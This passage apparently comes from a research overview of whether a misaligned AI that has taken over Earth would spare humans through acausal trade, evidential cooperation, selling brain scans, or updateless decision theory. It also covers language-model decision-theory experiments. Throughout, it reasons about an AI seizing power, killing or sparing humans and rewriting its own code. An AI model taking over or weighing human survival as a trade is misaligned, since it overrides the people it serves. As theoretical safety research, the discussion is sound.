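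In the LessWrong post *Universes can specialize* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman proposes that each universe should produce the goods in which it has the greatest comparative advantage. A universe controlled by a paperclipper has little to offer other universes except the survival of the particular people who live there. Aliens will trade for that only if they care about those people, and not just about how many happy people exist.

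Nobody knows how many alien civilisations would pay to help humans. One participant in an online discussion of Soares's views expected evolved minds to have more in common with each other than with AIs produced by machine learning, but thought it entirely possible that humans and aliens would have nothing in common. Some aliens might want things that humans would hate.

Weak concern could still be enough if many civilisations have it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, though each cares more about private goods. Everyone can be better off if they all contribute, even when nobody would contribute alone. The survival of a defeated species could be a good of this kind. Suppose 1,000 distant civilisations each value it at 0.05 planets, and the AI wants nine planets in return. No civilisation would give nine planets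 by itself. But if each gave 0.009 planets, the AI would get nine, and each civilisation would gain the equivalent of 0.041 planets.

These civilisations can't sign an agreement, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Each needs a reason to think the others will contribute if it does. ECL is meant to provide that reason, and Forethought tentatively suggests encouraging it.

### Selling stored minds to neighbours

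Soares thinks aliens could help more simply by buying the human brain scans that an AI might have stored. Long after the takeover, at the edge of the space it controls, the AI might meet aliens who feel sorry for the species it wiped out. They could pay it in matter or energy that it would turn into paperclips, then revive the humans and give them somewhere to live.

This would be ordinary trade. The aliens pay if and only if they receive the scans, so the dependence condition holds without either side having to predict the other, and even a CDT agent would have a reason to sell. Suppose storing the scans uses material the AI could have made into a million paperclips, and the AI estimates a 1% chance of ever meeting a buyer. It should store them if it expects such a buyer to pay more than 100 million paperclips, which would be a tiny fraction of the resources of a civilisation that controls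 galaxies.

A distant buyer has to do much more. According to Soares, it must simulate the AI or deduce its behaviour, then pay by taking actions in another universe that the AI values and can verify with high enough probability. He thinks this extra step adds nothing to the basic hope that kind aliens will pay, and gives people more chances to make optimistic mistakes. He thinks anyone who wants to discuss such hopes should discuss the sale of stored minds instead.

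He is right that the sale is simpler, but the prospect of selling scans gives the AI no reason to keep people alive once it has recorded them, unless it expects a living population to fetch a higher price. The AI would also have to meet another civilisation to make the sale. If the nearest one is 100 million light years away, Matolcsi's suggested lower limit, and both sides expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they will meet after about 50 million years. The stored humans wouldn't notice the wait, but the AI would have to keep the scans intact until then.

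An AI could sell copies of the same scans to every neighbour it met. This increases its possible income, but the first buyer could give copies away. The AI could also invent an appealing species and offer scans of it for sale. Buyers who couldn't tell real victims from invented ones might pay very little for either.

### Oesterheld's argument for cooperation without contact

ECL might give an AI a reason to be generous even if nobody offers it anything in return. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". He begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more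 by answering D than by answering C. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

The players also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about strange problems. A player who answers C therefore has reason to expect more of the others to answer C. Oesterheld concludes that such players should cooperate, and argues that agents scattered across a large universe are in a similar position.

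Oesterheld's argument needs several premises. The universe must be very large, or there must be many universes, so that many agents who reason alike exist. Some distant agents must make decisions that correlate with ours even though their goals differ. They must care about what happens far away from them, since otherwise nobody elsewhere could benefit them. We must also be able to learn something about what they want. He thinks studying biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about this.

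He gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or found a happy and creative society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Another agent, who cares about art, lives elsewhere in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery at little loss to herself. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

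A simple calculation shows the same gain. Suppose two civilisations each control a region with 100 units of resources. Each cares about both regions, and values what it gets in each region at the square root of the units spent on its goals there. If each spends everything on its own goals, each gets √100, or 10. If each spends 1 unit on the other's goals, each gets √99 + √1, or about 10.95. Spending 10 units on the other's goals gives each about 12.65, and an even split gives each about 14.14, so 10 units are enough to achieve almost two-thirds of the possible gain. With linear returns, the civilisations would gain nothing by exchanging equal amounts.

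The gift of 10 units lowers the giver's value by about 0.51, and the matching gift is worth 3.16. Giving therefore makes sense if it raises the chance of the matching gift by more than 16 percentage points.

Oesterheld also works out a case with any number of agents. Each can produce a benefit u for its own goals, or a benefit v for each of k other agents chosen at random. If they all decide alike, each agent can expect kv from helping, so it should help whenever kv is greater than u. When k is 1, that means giving no priority to its own goals. The number of selfish agents elsewhere doesn't affect the comparison, because their choices stay the same whatever this agent does. Oesterheld says the perfect symmetry in this case is unrealistic.

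Without symmetry, it is harder for a player to infer from their own generosity what others will give. Oesterheld imagines three players who hold different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake. The first has one of each and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. If a cake of each player's less preferred flavour is worth 1 to that player, their holdings are worth 3, 3 and 1. One way of sharing the cakes would raise these values to 5, 4 and 2, but countless other ways would also benefit everyone, so a player who sends some strawberry cake to the second player can't easily tell how much vanilla to expect in return.

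Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's goals. He argues against giving one's own goals extra weight, because others who reason the same way would do so too, and they would all miss exchanges in which the recipient gains only slightly more than the giver loses.

In ordinary acausal trade, each party wants to check that the other is cooperating. ECL usually requires no such check, according to a 2024 collection of answers to objections, also titled *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. The collection also suggests that learning a lot about the other party makes trade easier but ECL harder. One likely reason is that an agent's own choice gives it little evidence about another agent it already knows well. Johannes Treutlein, who wrote *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no sharp line between trade and ECL, because working out what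 a similar agent would do in a different position raises the same problems as bargaining with it.

### What Treutlein's model adds

Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although the agents never bargain. They have to settle on one of many possible compromises, and he hopes similar agents would independently choose one that follows from simple principles. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal.

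In one of his examples, Alice has linear returns, like the standard paperclipper. She controls 10 units of resources and values each unit spent on her goals at 1. Bob controls 5 units and has diminishing returns, so that x units spent on his goals in either place are worth √(2x) to him. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

Treutlein objects to choosing a compromise by putting everyone's values on a common scale and maximising their sum, because this can leave someone worse off than no deal. In this example, maximising the sum would give Alice 14 and Bob 2, so Bob would do better to refuse. The Nash solution gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8, with Alice spending 1.85 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spending 3.15 of his on hers. Even an AI with linear returns could therefore gain from cooperating with a civilisation whose returns diminish.

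Treutlein then asks how the gains change if agents are unsure what others want. Suppose there are two possible goals, and each agent thinks any distant agent has the other goal with probability z. In a large universe, nearly everything an agent values depends on what distant agents do, so its actions in its own region matter mainly as evidence of what those agents do. If returns grow with the square root of resources spent, agents in his model spend a share z²/(z² + (1 − z)²) of their resources on the other goal. The table shows this share and the resulting gains. The last column assumes logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources.

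| Belief that a distant agent has the other goal | Share spent on the other goal, square-root returns | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, dividing a small z by ten divides the gain by about a hundred. Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". Each side expects to meet fewer agents who can help it, and each of those agents also helps less. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls much more slowly. If agents are certain that everyone shares their goal, no trade is possible.

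These figures assume that all the agents would start from the same probabilities if they didn't know which agent they were. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption might reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

He also proves that cooperation can be stable among agents who follow EDT. In what he calls a dependency equilibrium, each agent makes the choice it expects to turn out best, treating that choice as evidence about what the others will do. Any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as ordinary selfish play is such an equilibrium, but so is selfish play. The theorem therefore shows that generosity could be rational for an AI with the right beliefs about others, but not whether an AI would have those beliefs.

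### Doubts about the correlations

Anthony DiGiovanni raises a more basic doubt in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). He finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would make ECL useless for most trades, since a paperclipper gains nothing from evidence that other paperclippers are generous to humans. He thinks this doubt applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

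In the earlier example with 100 units, the best gift depends heavily on how much a civilisation's giving raises the chance of a matching gift. If giving raises that chance by d, the best gift is 100d²/(1 + d²) units. This is 20 units if d is 0.5, but only about a quarter of a unit if d is 0.05. A weak correlation therefore still justifies a very small gift, which may be enough to spare a planet. If d is zero, the best gift is zero, even if the other side wants very little.

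Some defenders of ECL reply that agents in different positions can still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit, from now on, to benefiting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. A paperclipper and an alien democracy might choose alike even though they would carry out the commitment very differently. One participant in the discussion called whether they would do so a major crux for how common ECL is, and that seems right. If such different minds would both find the commitment natural, their choices could be considerably correlated. But an AI might instead choose by asking what would produce the most paperclips in its own situation, and its choice may then provide little evidence about what an alien democracy would do.

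ECL still interests only a minority of the people who study such questions. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023 and posted in 2025, Jim Buhler argues that ECL shouldn't change which problems people choose to work on, though he no longer stands by everything in the piece. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities".

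### Would defeated humans be among those who benefit?

An AI that practised ECL would not automatically help the people in its power. If Bob had no units in Treutlein's example, no agreement could leave Alice with more than 10, so she would keep everything. Humans would be in Bob's position after a takeover, with nothing to trade.

Treutlein also shows that a group of agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves. If a compromise required powerful agents to spend resources on a powerless one that none of them cared about, the powerful agents could all gain by excluding the powerless one.

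Humans would do better if another powerful agent cared about them. If a third agent, Carol, has plenty of resources and wants Bob to flourish, Alice can expect more from Carol by treating Bob well. In the takeover case, Alice is the AI, Bob is humanity, and Carol could be a civilisation of successful humans, or aliens who care about other evolved species.

Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* gives a reason why the weak might benefit even without a Carol. An agent may help another that can never help it back, because doing so makes it more likely that agents in similar positions will help it. An AI that spares humans might thereby gain evidence that some stronger being, facing the same choice about the AI, will spare it too. But the paper also holds that this benefit comes only from helping other superrational cooperators. Few humans have made a decision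 on such grounds, so it isn't obvious that humanity would qualify.

The reward would also be small. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that some being has as much power over it as it has over humans, and that sparing humans makes this being 50 percentage points likelier to spare the AI. If sparing means leaving one planet, the AI gives up a planet for an expected return of 0.005 planets. An AI with linear returns to resources should refuse. An AI with diminishing returns might accept, because a planet could be worth over 200 times as much to it when it would otherwise have nothing as when it has plenty to spare.

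In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Lukas Finnveden explains that ECL gives agents a reason to benefit the values of others whose decisions may correlate with their own, if those others have "universe-wide values" and so care about events far away. In his work on ECL and AI from the same year, he asks whether humans can benefit the values of distant AIs, and whether human choices are analogous to those AIs' choices.

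An AI would spare humans because of ECL only if both questions had favourable answers with the roles reversed. The AI can certainly benefit the values of powerful humans elsewhere if they care what happens to Earth. Its choice is less clearly analogous to theirs. A successful human civilisation and a paperclipper might both be deciding whether to spend a billionth of their resources on goals other than their own, which makes their problems look alike. But evolution and culture shaped the humans, while machine learning shaped the paperclipper, and DiGiovanni's doubt applies directly to such a pair.

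ECL also directs help towards values, and the agents who hold those values may want other things more than they want Earth spared. If most evolved civilisations want art or happy minds and have no special interest in rescuing the defeated, an AI that served them would make art or happy minds. Suppose it set aside a billionth of the reachable universe, or a trillion stars, for the values of evolved species. Leaving humans one planet would use almost none of this, but a year's delay at Ord's rate would use a fifth of it. The AI might well decide that the average alien would rather have the extra 200 billion stars.

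### Christiano and Soares

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful. Like Greenblatt, he thinks an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, so even a very weak reason to spare them might be enough. An AI might have a slight intrinsic kindness towards the species that created it, but Christiano thinks decision-theoretic reasons are more important, insofar as one can separate the two. These include acausal trade and ECL, which he thinks is enough to make an AI care a tiny amount about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. He has no strong view on whether ECL or acausal trade matters more.

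In Treutlein's square-root model, an AI would devote a trillionth of its resources to another goal if it thought that one in a million of the agents it might cooperate with had that goal, and a billionth if it thought that about one in 32,000 did. These thresholds are low, but for this claim to hold, the goal must be the survival of defeated species, not evolved values in general. The AI must also have diminishing returns or cooperate with agents who do.

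Soares replied that ECL had looked like nonsense whenever he examined it closely. He meant to explain why people's hopes for it seemed confused, but said this wasn't a priority. He did find the sale of stored minds to aliens plausible, and he didn't claim high confidence that humans would get nothing. He hadn't thought much about whether humans would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere, because he thought these outcomes mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

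Christiano and Soares both allow that a small human population might survive, and they disagree mainly about why. Christiano thinks an AI's own reasoning could lead it to spare humans, while Soares would credit kind aliens. Soares's demand that a partner's behaviour really depend on the AI's is a serious challenge to ECL, where that dependence has to come from similarity alone. But he didn't develop it into a detailed criticism in that exchange, and DiGiovanni's doubt about correlations is more specific.

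Greenblatt's position is close to Christiano's. He thinks AIs will probably be slightly cooperative, either for moral reasons or for decision-theoretic ones, mainly ECL. He adds that it would be insane to depend on this.

### Bostrom's proposals

Designers who couldn't specify what humans value might follow Bostrom's 2014 proposal and give their AI the goal of serving AIs elsewhere. With that goal, the AI wouldn't need to accept ECL or expect payment to serve them.

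This could help only if some AIs elsewhere have good goals, but perhaps not many would need to. Suppose one in a thousand serves the species that built it, and the new AI divides its resources in proportion. Then 10^18 stars would be used for what evolved species value. Whether humans got any would still depend on what those species wanted. The designers would also have to control their AI well enough to give it this unusual goal, so the proposal doesn't help with an AI whose goals are an accident of training.

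Bostrom returned to the subject a decade later in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, which argues that powerful beings, natural or artificial, near or far, may already exist and may have settled on norms for how civilisations should behave. If this "cosmic host" exists, humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build AIs that respect its norms instead of serving human interests alone. A misaligned AI that believed in such a host would also have a prudential reason to respect its norms, and would spare humans if it thought the norms protected weaker species. But it might equally conclude that the host doesn't care about humans.

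*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes an experiment on how belief in a cosmic host might affect an AI's choices. Language models that took on various philosophical outlooks proposed six amendments to each of the 37 clauses of a draft constitution for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The amendments were then combined into two constitutions, one for an AI with 10% credence in a cosmic host and one for an AI with 90%. With these constitutions in their prompts, leading models chose between options such as promoting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. The experiment measures how far a written constitution can steer present-day models. An AI that had taken over would have to form its own view of whether a host exists and what it wants.

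## Whether an AI would keep the bargain once it knows it has won

An AI that has taken over Earth, and is certain that its world is real, gains nothing in its own branch by sparing humans. It would give up at least a planet, and whatever it received in return would arrive in another branch or somewhere no signal can reach. The bargain may have looked attractive before the AI knew who would win, but once it knows it has won, it can keep the planet and nobody can punish it for doing so.

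In the earlier example, humans keep control in a tenth of histories and give the AI ten planets in each, while the AI gives up one planet in each of the others. Sparing humans gains the AI an average of 0.1 planets across all histories, but it loses one planet in any history where it has won.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle has the same structure. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, on heads, gives $10,000 to an agent it predicts would have paid $100 on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but an agent that has already seen tails only loses $100 by paying.

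A thousand agents who each play once with a policy of paying end up with about $4.95 million in total, while a thousand refusers end up with nothing. But every payer who saw tails is $100 poorer than a refuser who did. Whether paying is rational depends on which of these comparisons matters.

An updateless agent chooses its policy by weighing every outcome at its probability before the coin toss. The policy can assign different actions to heads and tails, so the agent still responds to the result. But when it sees tails, it takes the action the policy assigns to tails, without reweighing the outcomes at their new odds.

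In the takeover case, tails means the AI wins, and heads means humans caught it in testing or never launched it. On heads, humans spend some of their resources on the AI's goals if they predict that it would have spared them had it won. The AI that won could have lost, and in that case a policy of sparing humans would have benefited it.

The AI's odds are much less favourable than those in the puzzle. With a fair coin and these prizes, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. In the example with ten planets, let p be the chance that humans pay an AI that would have spared them, and q the chance that they pay one that would not. Sparing humans is worthwhile for the AI if 0.1 × (p − q) × 10 is more than 0.9, which requires p − q to be above 0.9. Humans who can't predict the AI that well have to offer more. If they offer 100 planets, p − q only needs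 to be above 0.09.

### Which decision theories support which route

In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of an interview, Christiano prefers to think of CDT, EDT and UDT in terms of two separate choices rather than as three points on one scale. One is whether an agent should count only what its act causes or also what its act is evidence for. The other is whether it should decide from what it knows now or from an earlier state of knowledge. An EDT agent that decides from what it knows now cooperates with its twin but refuses to pay after the coin lands tails.

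*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The first box holds a thousand dollars, and the second holds a million if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand behind after seeing the million. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer tells it anything about what they contain. An FDT agent takes only the second box, because it considers what the predictor would have done if the agent's decision procedure had a different output.

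An AI that has won may know only that successful humans exist in other branches. In that case, sparing its own humans can still be evidence that those other humans kept their side of the bargain. If the AI is intelligent enough to work out what they did, sparing its own humans gives it no further evidence. An AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can therefore lose its reason to keep the bargain as it learns more about what those humans did.

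The table assumes that the payment is large enough and that the AI values what it would receive, wherever it arrives.

| | AI may be in a rewarding simulation | AI knows its world is real, but not whether a payer elsewhere has paid | AI knows that no payment will come, or that it will come regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Spares humans | Takes everything | Takes everything |
| EDT | Spares humans | Spares humans if doing so is evidence of payment | Takes everything |
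| FDT | Spares humans | Spares humans if the payer's prediction depends on its decision procedure | Spares humans if it sets aside what it has learned, as with transparent boxes |
| UDT | Spares humans | Spares humans if that policy looked best beforehand | Spares humans if that policy looked best beforehand |

The last column includes an AI that discovers alignment was so hard that humans succeeded nowhere. The middle column applies only to an AI that cares about other branches or distant places. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own branch would have no use for planets in another branch, even if it followed EDT.

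The table omits the route Soares found most plausible, selling stored brain scans to neighbouring aliens, because this is ordinary trade, which all four theories support.

### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

A CDT agent can notice that its decision rule will lose it money and change its own code. Suppose it does this on Monday, expecting to meet Newcomb's predictor later that week. If the predictor will scan it on Tuesday, becoming a one-boxer before then will cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box. If the predictor scanned it on Sunday, the box is already full or empty, and becoming a one-boxer would only cost it $1,000. The agent therefore writes code that takes one box if the scan comes after the rewrite and both boxes if it came before.

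The new code has the same gap for acausal trade. A trading partner in another branch predicts the AI from what the two branches have in common, such as the AI's design and training data, all of which was in place before the branches separated. Rewriting the code later can't affect that prediction, so a CDT agent has no causal reason to include such bargains in its new policy. Its successor follows that policy and ignores them too.

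A CDT agent that thought of rewriting its code before two branches separated would have an ordinary causal reason to bind itself. If it changed its code in January and the branches separated in June, the change would affect what humans find in both branches when they study the AI. But only branches that separated after January would count, and Soares thinks humans very rarely succeed in branches that separated from ours so recently. The AI would also need enough control over its own code while humans could still stop it.

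The binding step in Matolcsi's proposal works for a CDT agent for a similar reason, because the AI takes that step while it still thinks it may be in a simulation. If the change to its code holds, what the AI learns afterwards doesn't matter.

### How far back an updateless agent should go

An agent following UDT chooses the policy that looked best at some earlier time, but UDT doesn't specify how much earlier. In the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes a passage in which Christiano calls the choice between EDT and UDT difficult. Christiano has no doubt that he should commit to something like UDT from now on, and he is happy to judge decisions based on roughly what he knew in 2012. He is much less sure about going back to 2011, when he had just begun thinking about these arguments. He could also go back to an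 idealised version of his first coherent beliefs, a state where he hardly knew his own values, or one where he didn't know basic facts of arithmetic.

A winning AI could reach a different answer from each of these starting points. If the bargain offers it ten planets in exchange for one, an AI that reasons from what it knows after its victory loses a planet by sparing humans. If it reasons from what it knew when humans had a one-in-ten chance of winning, it gains 0.1 planets on average. If it reasons from an earlier point, when it gave even odds to alignment being easy or hopeless, the earlier figures imply an average gain of nearly four planets. This last step resembles Christiano's question about arithmetic, because the difficulty of alignment may be a mathematical fact.

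Going further back doesn't always help humans, because an agent that sets aside its evidence must also consider the odd possibilities that the evidence had ruled out. Suppose the AI once thought there was a 2% chance that somebody elsewhere would reward its ruthlessness with ten planets. That chance is worth 0.2 planets on average, which turns the gain of 0.1 into a loss of 0.1. An updateless agent would have to count this possibility even after learning that no one would give the reward.

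One response is to let the agent revise its original probabilities. A comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* describes a version in which the agent may do this when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about how to set the probabilities. A misaligned AI may need this flexibility, because it may never have thought about distant payers before it took over. But an agent that can revise its probabilities might also revise them in a way that removes its reason to pay.

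An updateless agent might also choose not to remain updateless. The same commenter knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose to keep using UDT, and suspected that it wouldn't, because an agent choosing what its later self should do faces a different decision from the one its later self will face. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of UDT. Results of this kind depend on conditions, and nobody knows whether an AI that emerged from training by accident would satisfy them.

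### Not knowing whose values one has

Ngo hoped in a comment that a fully worked-out updateless decision theory (UDT) would go "all the way back", to a point where an agent is uncertain which agent it is. A paperclipper reasoning from that point would not know whether it would turn out to want paperclips or be one of the humans. Suppose it gave each an even chance and scored the whole reachable universe as 1 for either side. Giving up one star would then lower the paperclipper's score by at most one part in 10^21. If survival around a single star was worth even a thousandth to humans, the expected gain from sparing them would be at least 10^18 times the expected loss.

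The calculation requires a common scale for comparing the two sets of values, and decision theory doesn't provide one. The AI would also need some standard for judging policies after setting its own goals aside. It might use the preferences it had earlier in training, including any about how its goals should change, but those may have been no better for humans than its final goals.

Another commenter, who shared Ngo's intuition, described the step as an extension of FDT. An FDT agent already accepts that its decision doesn't belong to it alone, but it still judges the results by its own goals. In Ngo's version, it would stop giving those goals priority too. Ngo weakly disagreed that humans would have to build such a theory into their AIs, because an AI that became much more coherent as it grew more capable might reach it on its own. But he acknowledged strong evidence against this, since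 humans are fairly close to being able to remake the universe and have not adopted such a theory.

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano approached the subject from ethics, asking which AIs would be good successors to humanity even if nobody had aligned them. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* summarises the essay as distinguishing AIs whose preferences humans could endorse from AIs that are merely able to suffer, and as using the golden rule as a guide to how humans should treat AIs.

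He imagines humans simulating Earth repeatedly until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its people the real world and handing it over to them. Since these people would run on computers, they would think much faster than biological humans and have less to fear from ecological disaster or AIs of their own. Humans would give them so much because civilisations in similar positions would want each other to do the same. Suppose a civilisation has a 60% chance of surviving alone, but its universe has a 95% chance of ending up in good hands if it gives way to a simulated successor. If all such civilisations follow the policy, and each receives on average as much as it gives away, each can expect 0.95 of a universe instead of 0.6.

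Handing control to a simulated civilisation works only if that civilisation would have done the same. If humans handed control to anyone at all, they would be a "cooperate-rock", meaning something that cooperates whatever others do and so gives them no reason to cooperate in return. Christiano's rule is therefore to match the probability of releasing a civilisation to one's estimate of how likely it is to run the same scheme. A civilisation judged 30% likely to run it would have a 30% chance of release. This likelihood is hard to estimate because the people in the simulation would themselves be trying to predict others.

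A victorious AI that followed the golden rule would consider how it would want a victor to treat it if it had lost. It would then spare a defeated species that would have spared it, which is close to the bargain Matolcsi proposes. But Christiano was asking which AIs humans should be willing to create, and his argument gives no reason to expect an AI that emerged by accident to follow the rule. A paperclipper doesn't follow the golden rule, so it would keep the bargain only if it had Ngo's kind of updatelessness or expected to get more paperclips by doing so.

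### Critics of FDT and updatelessness

Wolfgang Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), thinks the theory gives absurd advice in the very cases where it is supposed to do better than its rivals. *On Functional Decision Theory* imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". An AI that has already won could likewise argue that losing is no longer a possibility. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

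Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. An agent that can see a million dollars in the transparent box leaves with $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes, so CDT does better in that situation. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent gets to see a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should consider this, but the result depends on the environment, since somebody might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents.

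In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man might never have existed. Since he values existing even if he is miserable, FDT tells him to have them. An FDT agent in this family has a worse life than a CDT agent would, because it has children to secure an existence it already has.

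Schwarz's technical objection is to supposing that FDT has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the supposition would imply both that the box holds a million dollars and that it is empty. Even if a better account avoids this problem, it must specify how much else changes under the supposition. An AI that supposes its procedure outputs "spare the humans" has to know whether the same procedure would also have it give planets to every other weak species. If so, the bargain could require the AI to give up much more.

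Schwarz would make an agent cooperate by changing what it wants rather than its decision rule. For example, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own stays silent under causal decision theory. For a misaligned AI, this approach amounts to hoping that it cares about humans a little.

Even if these theories are right, AIs need not come to follow them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, though written by someone who favours one-boxing, finds no clear selection pressure towards it. One-boxers would not necessarily grow richer and displace two-boxers, because a CDT agent can commit in advance to taking one box in any Newcomb-like problem it expects to meet. CDT agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate by causal means. General intelligence might lead an AI to endorse one-boxing, but no neutral measure shows that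 one-boxing is better. The post adds that some kinds of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, select for CDT-like behaviour in Newcomb-like problems.

As described earlier, a CDT agent can't commit in advance to bargains with partners it can't affect. Competition between AIs doesn't favour acausal trade either. Rival AIs in the same branch compete for what is in that branch, and an AI that keeps its bargain gives up a planet there and receives its reward outside the branch. But one planet out of a reachable universe is too small a loss to matter much, so competition would do little to remove the disposition to keep such bargains once an AI had it. How an AI would acquire that disposition remains unexplained.

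### What language models say and do

Language models provide the only direct evidence about how AIs approach these problems. In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models that understood decision theory better or scored higher on general benchmarks were more likely to take one box. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says that DTBench, the benchmark built from these questions, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%. Another 130 ask about attitudes and have no correct answer.

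Newer models continue the pattern. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that every model tested took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found the same with models from early 2026 and also tested them on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. The models were "thirders", meaning that they counted each awakening separately and so gave heads a probability of one-third on waking. An AI that counted copies of itself in the same way would give more weight to being in one of many rewarding simulations.

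Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. But *Opus 4.7 Part 1* includes a complaint that some attitude questions don't measure what they seem to. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will make an agent behave more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

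Tests of behaviour give more mixed results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

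The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly pursuing their own payoffs. Some treated the similarity score, b, as the probability that the other player would match their choice, and usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, cooperating is then worth 3b − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better whenever b is above one-third, which is the dependence condition in its simplest form. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as fixed, as CDT requires.

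However, Kundu and colleagues also found that it made little difference what the similarity score measured. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. These models did not check whether the dependence was real, but a superintelligence deciding whether to give up a planet would have strong reason to do so.

Training can also change a model's views quite easily. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a 2026 experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a language model, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gained one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained two points and the other lost one. The training scored each of 16 attempts by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than the group average. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight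 defect. The cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07, so the training reinforces defection, even though each attempt would earn one point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected.

After 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and only two moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this case, it still never agreed. The experimenters chose a very simple setting where the effect would take little effort to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models, or whether developers could easily override it. But the result does show that a few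 games can shift a model's stated philosophy, which makes that philosophy a poor guide to what a differently trained successor would think.

The same experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. If these stated preferences are real, they are good news for humans, since FDT can support keeping the bargain even in the last column of the table. But models learn from text that includes years of argument in favour of FDT, and *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Kimi's answers about LessWrong show how much a model's answer can depend on whose opinion the question brings to mind.

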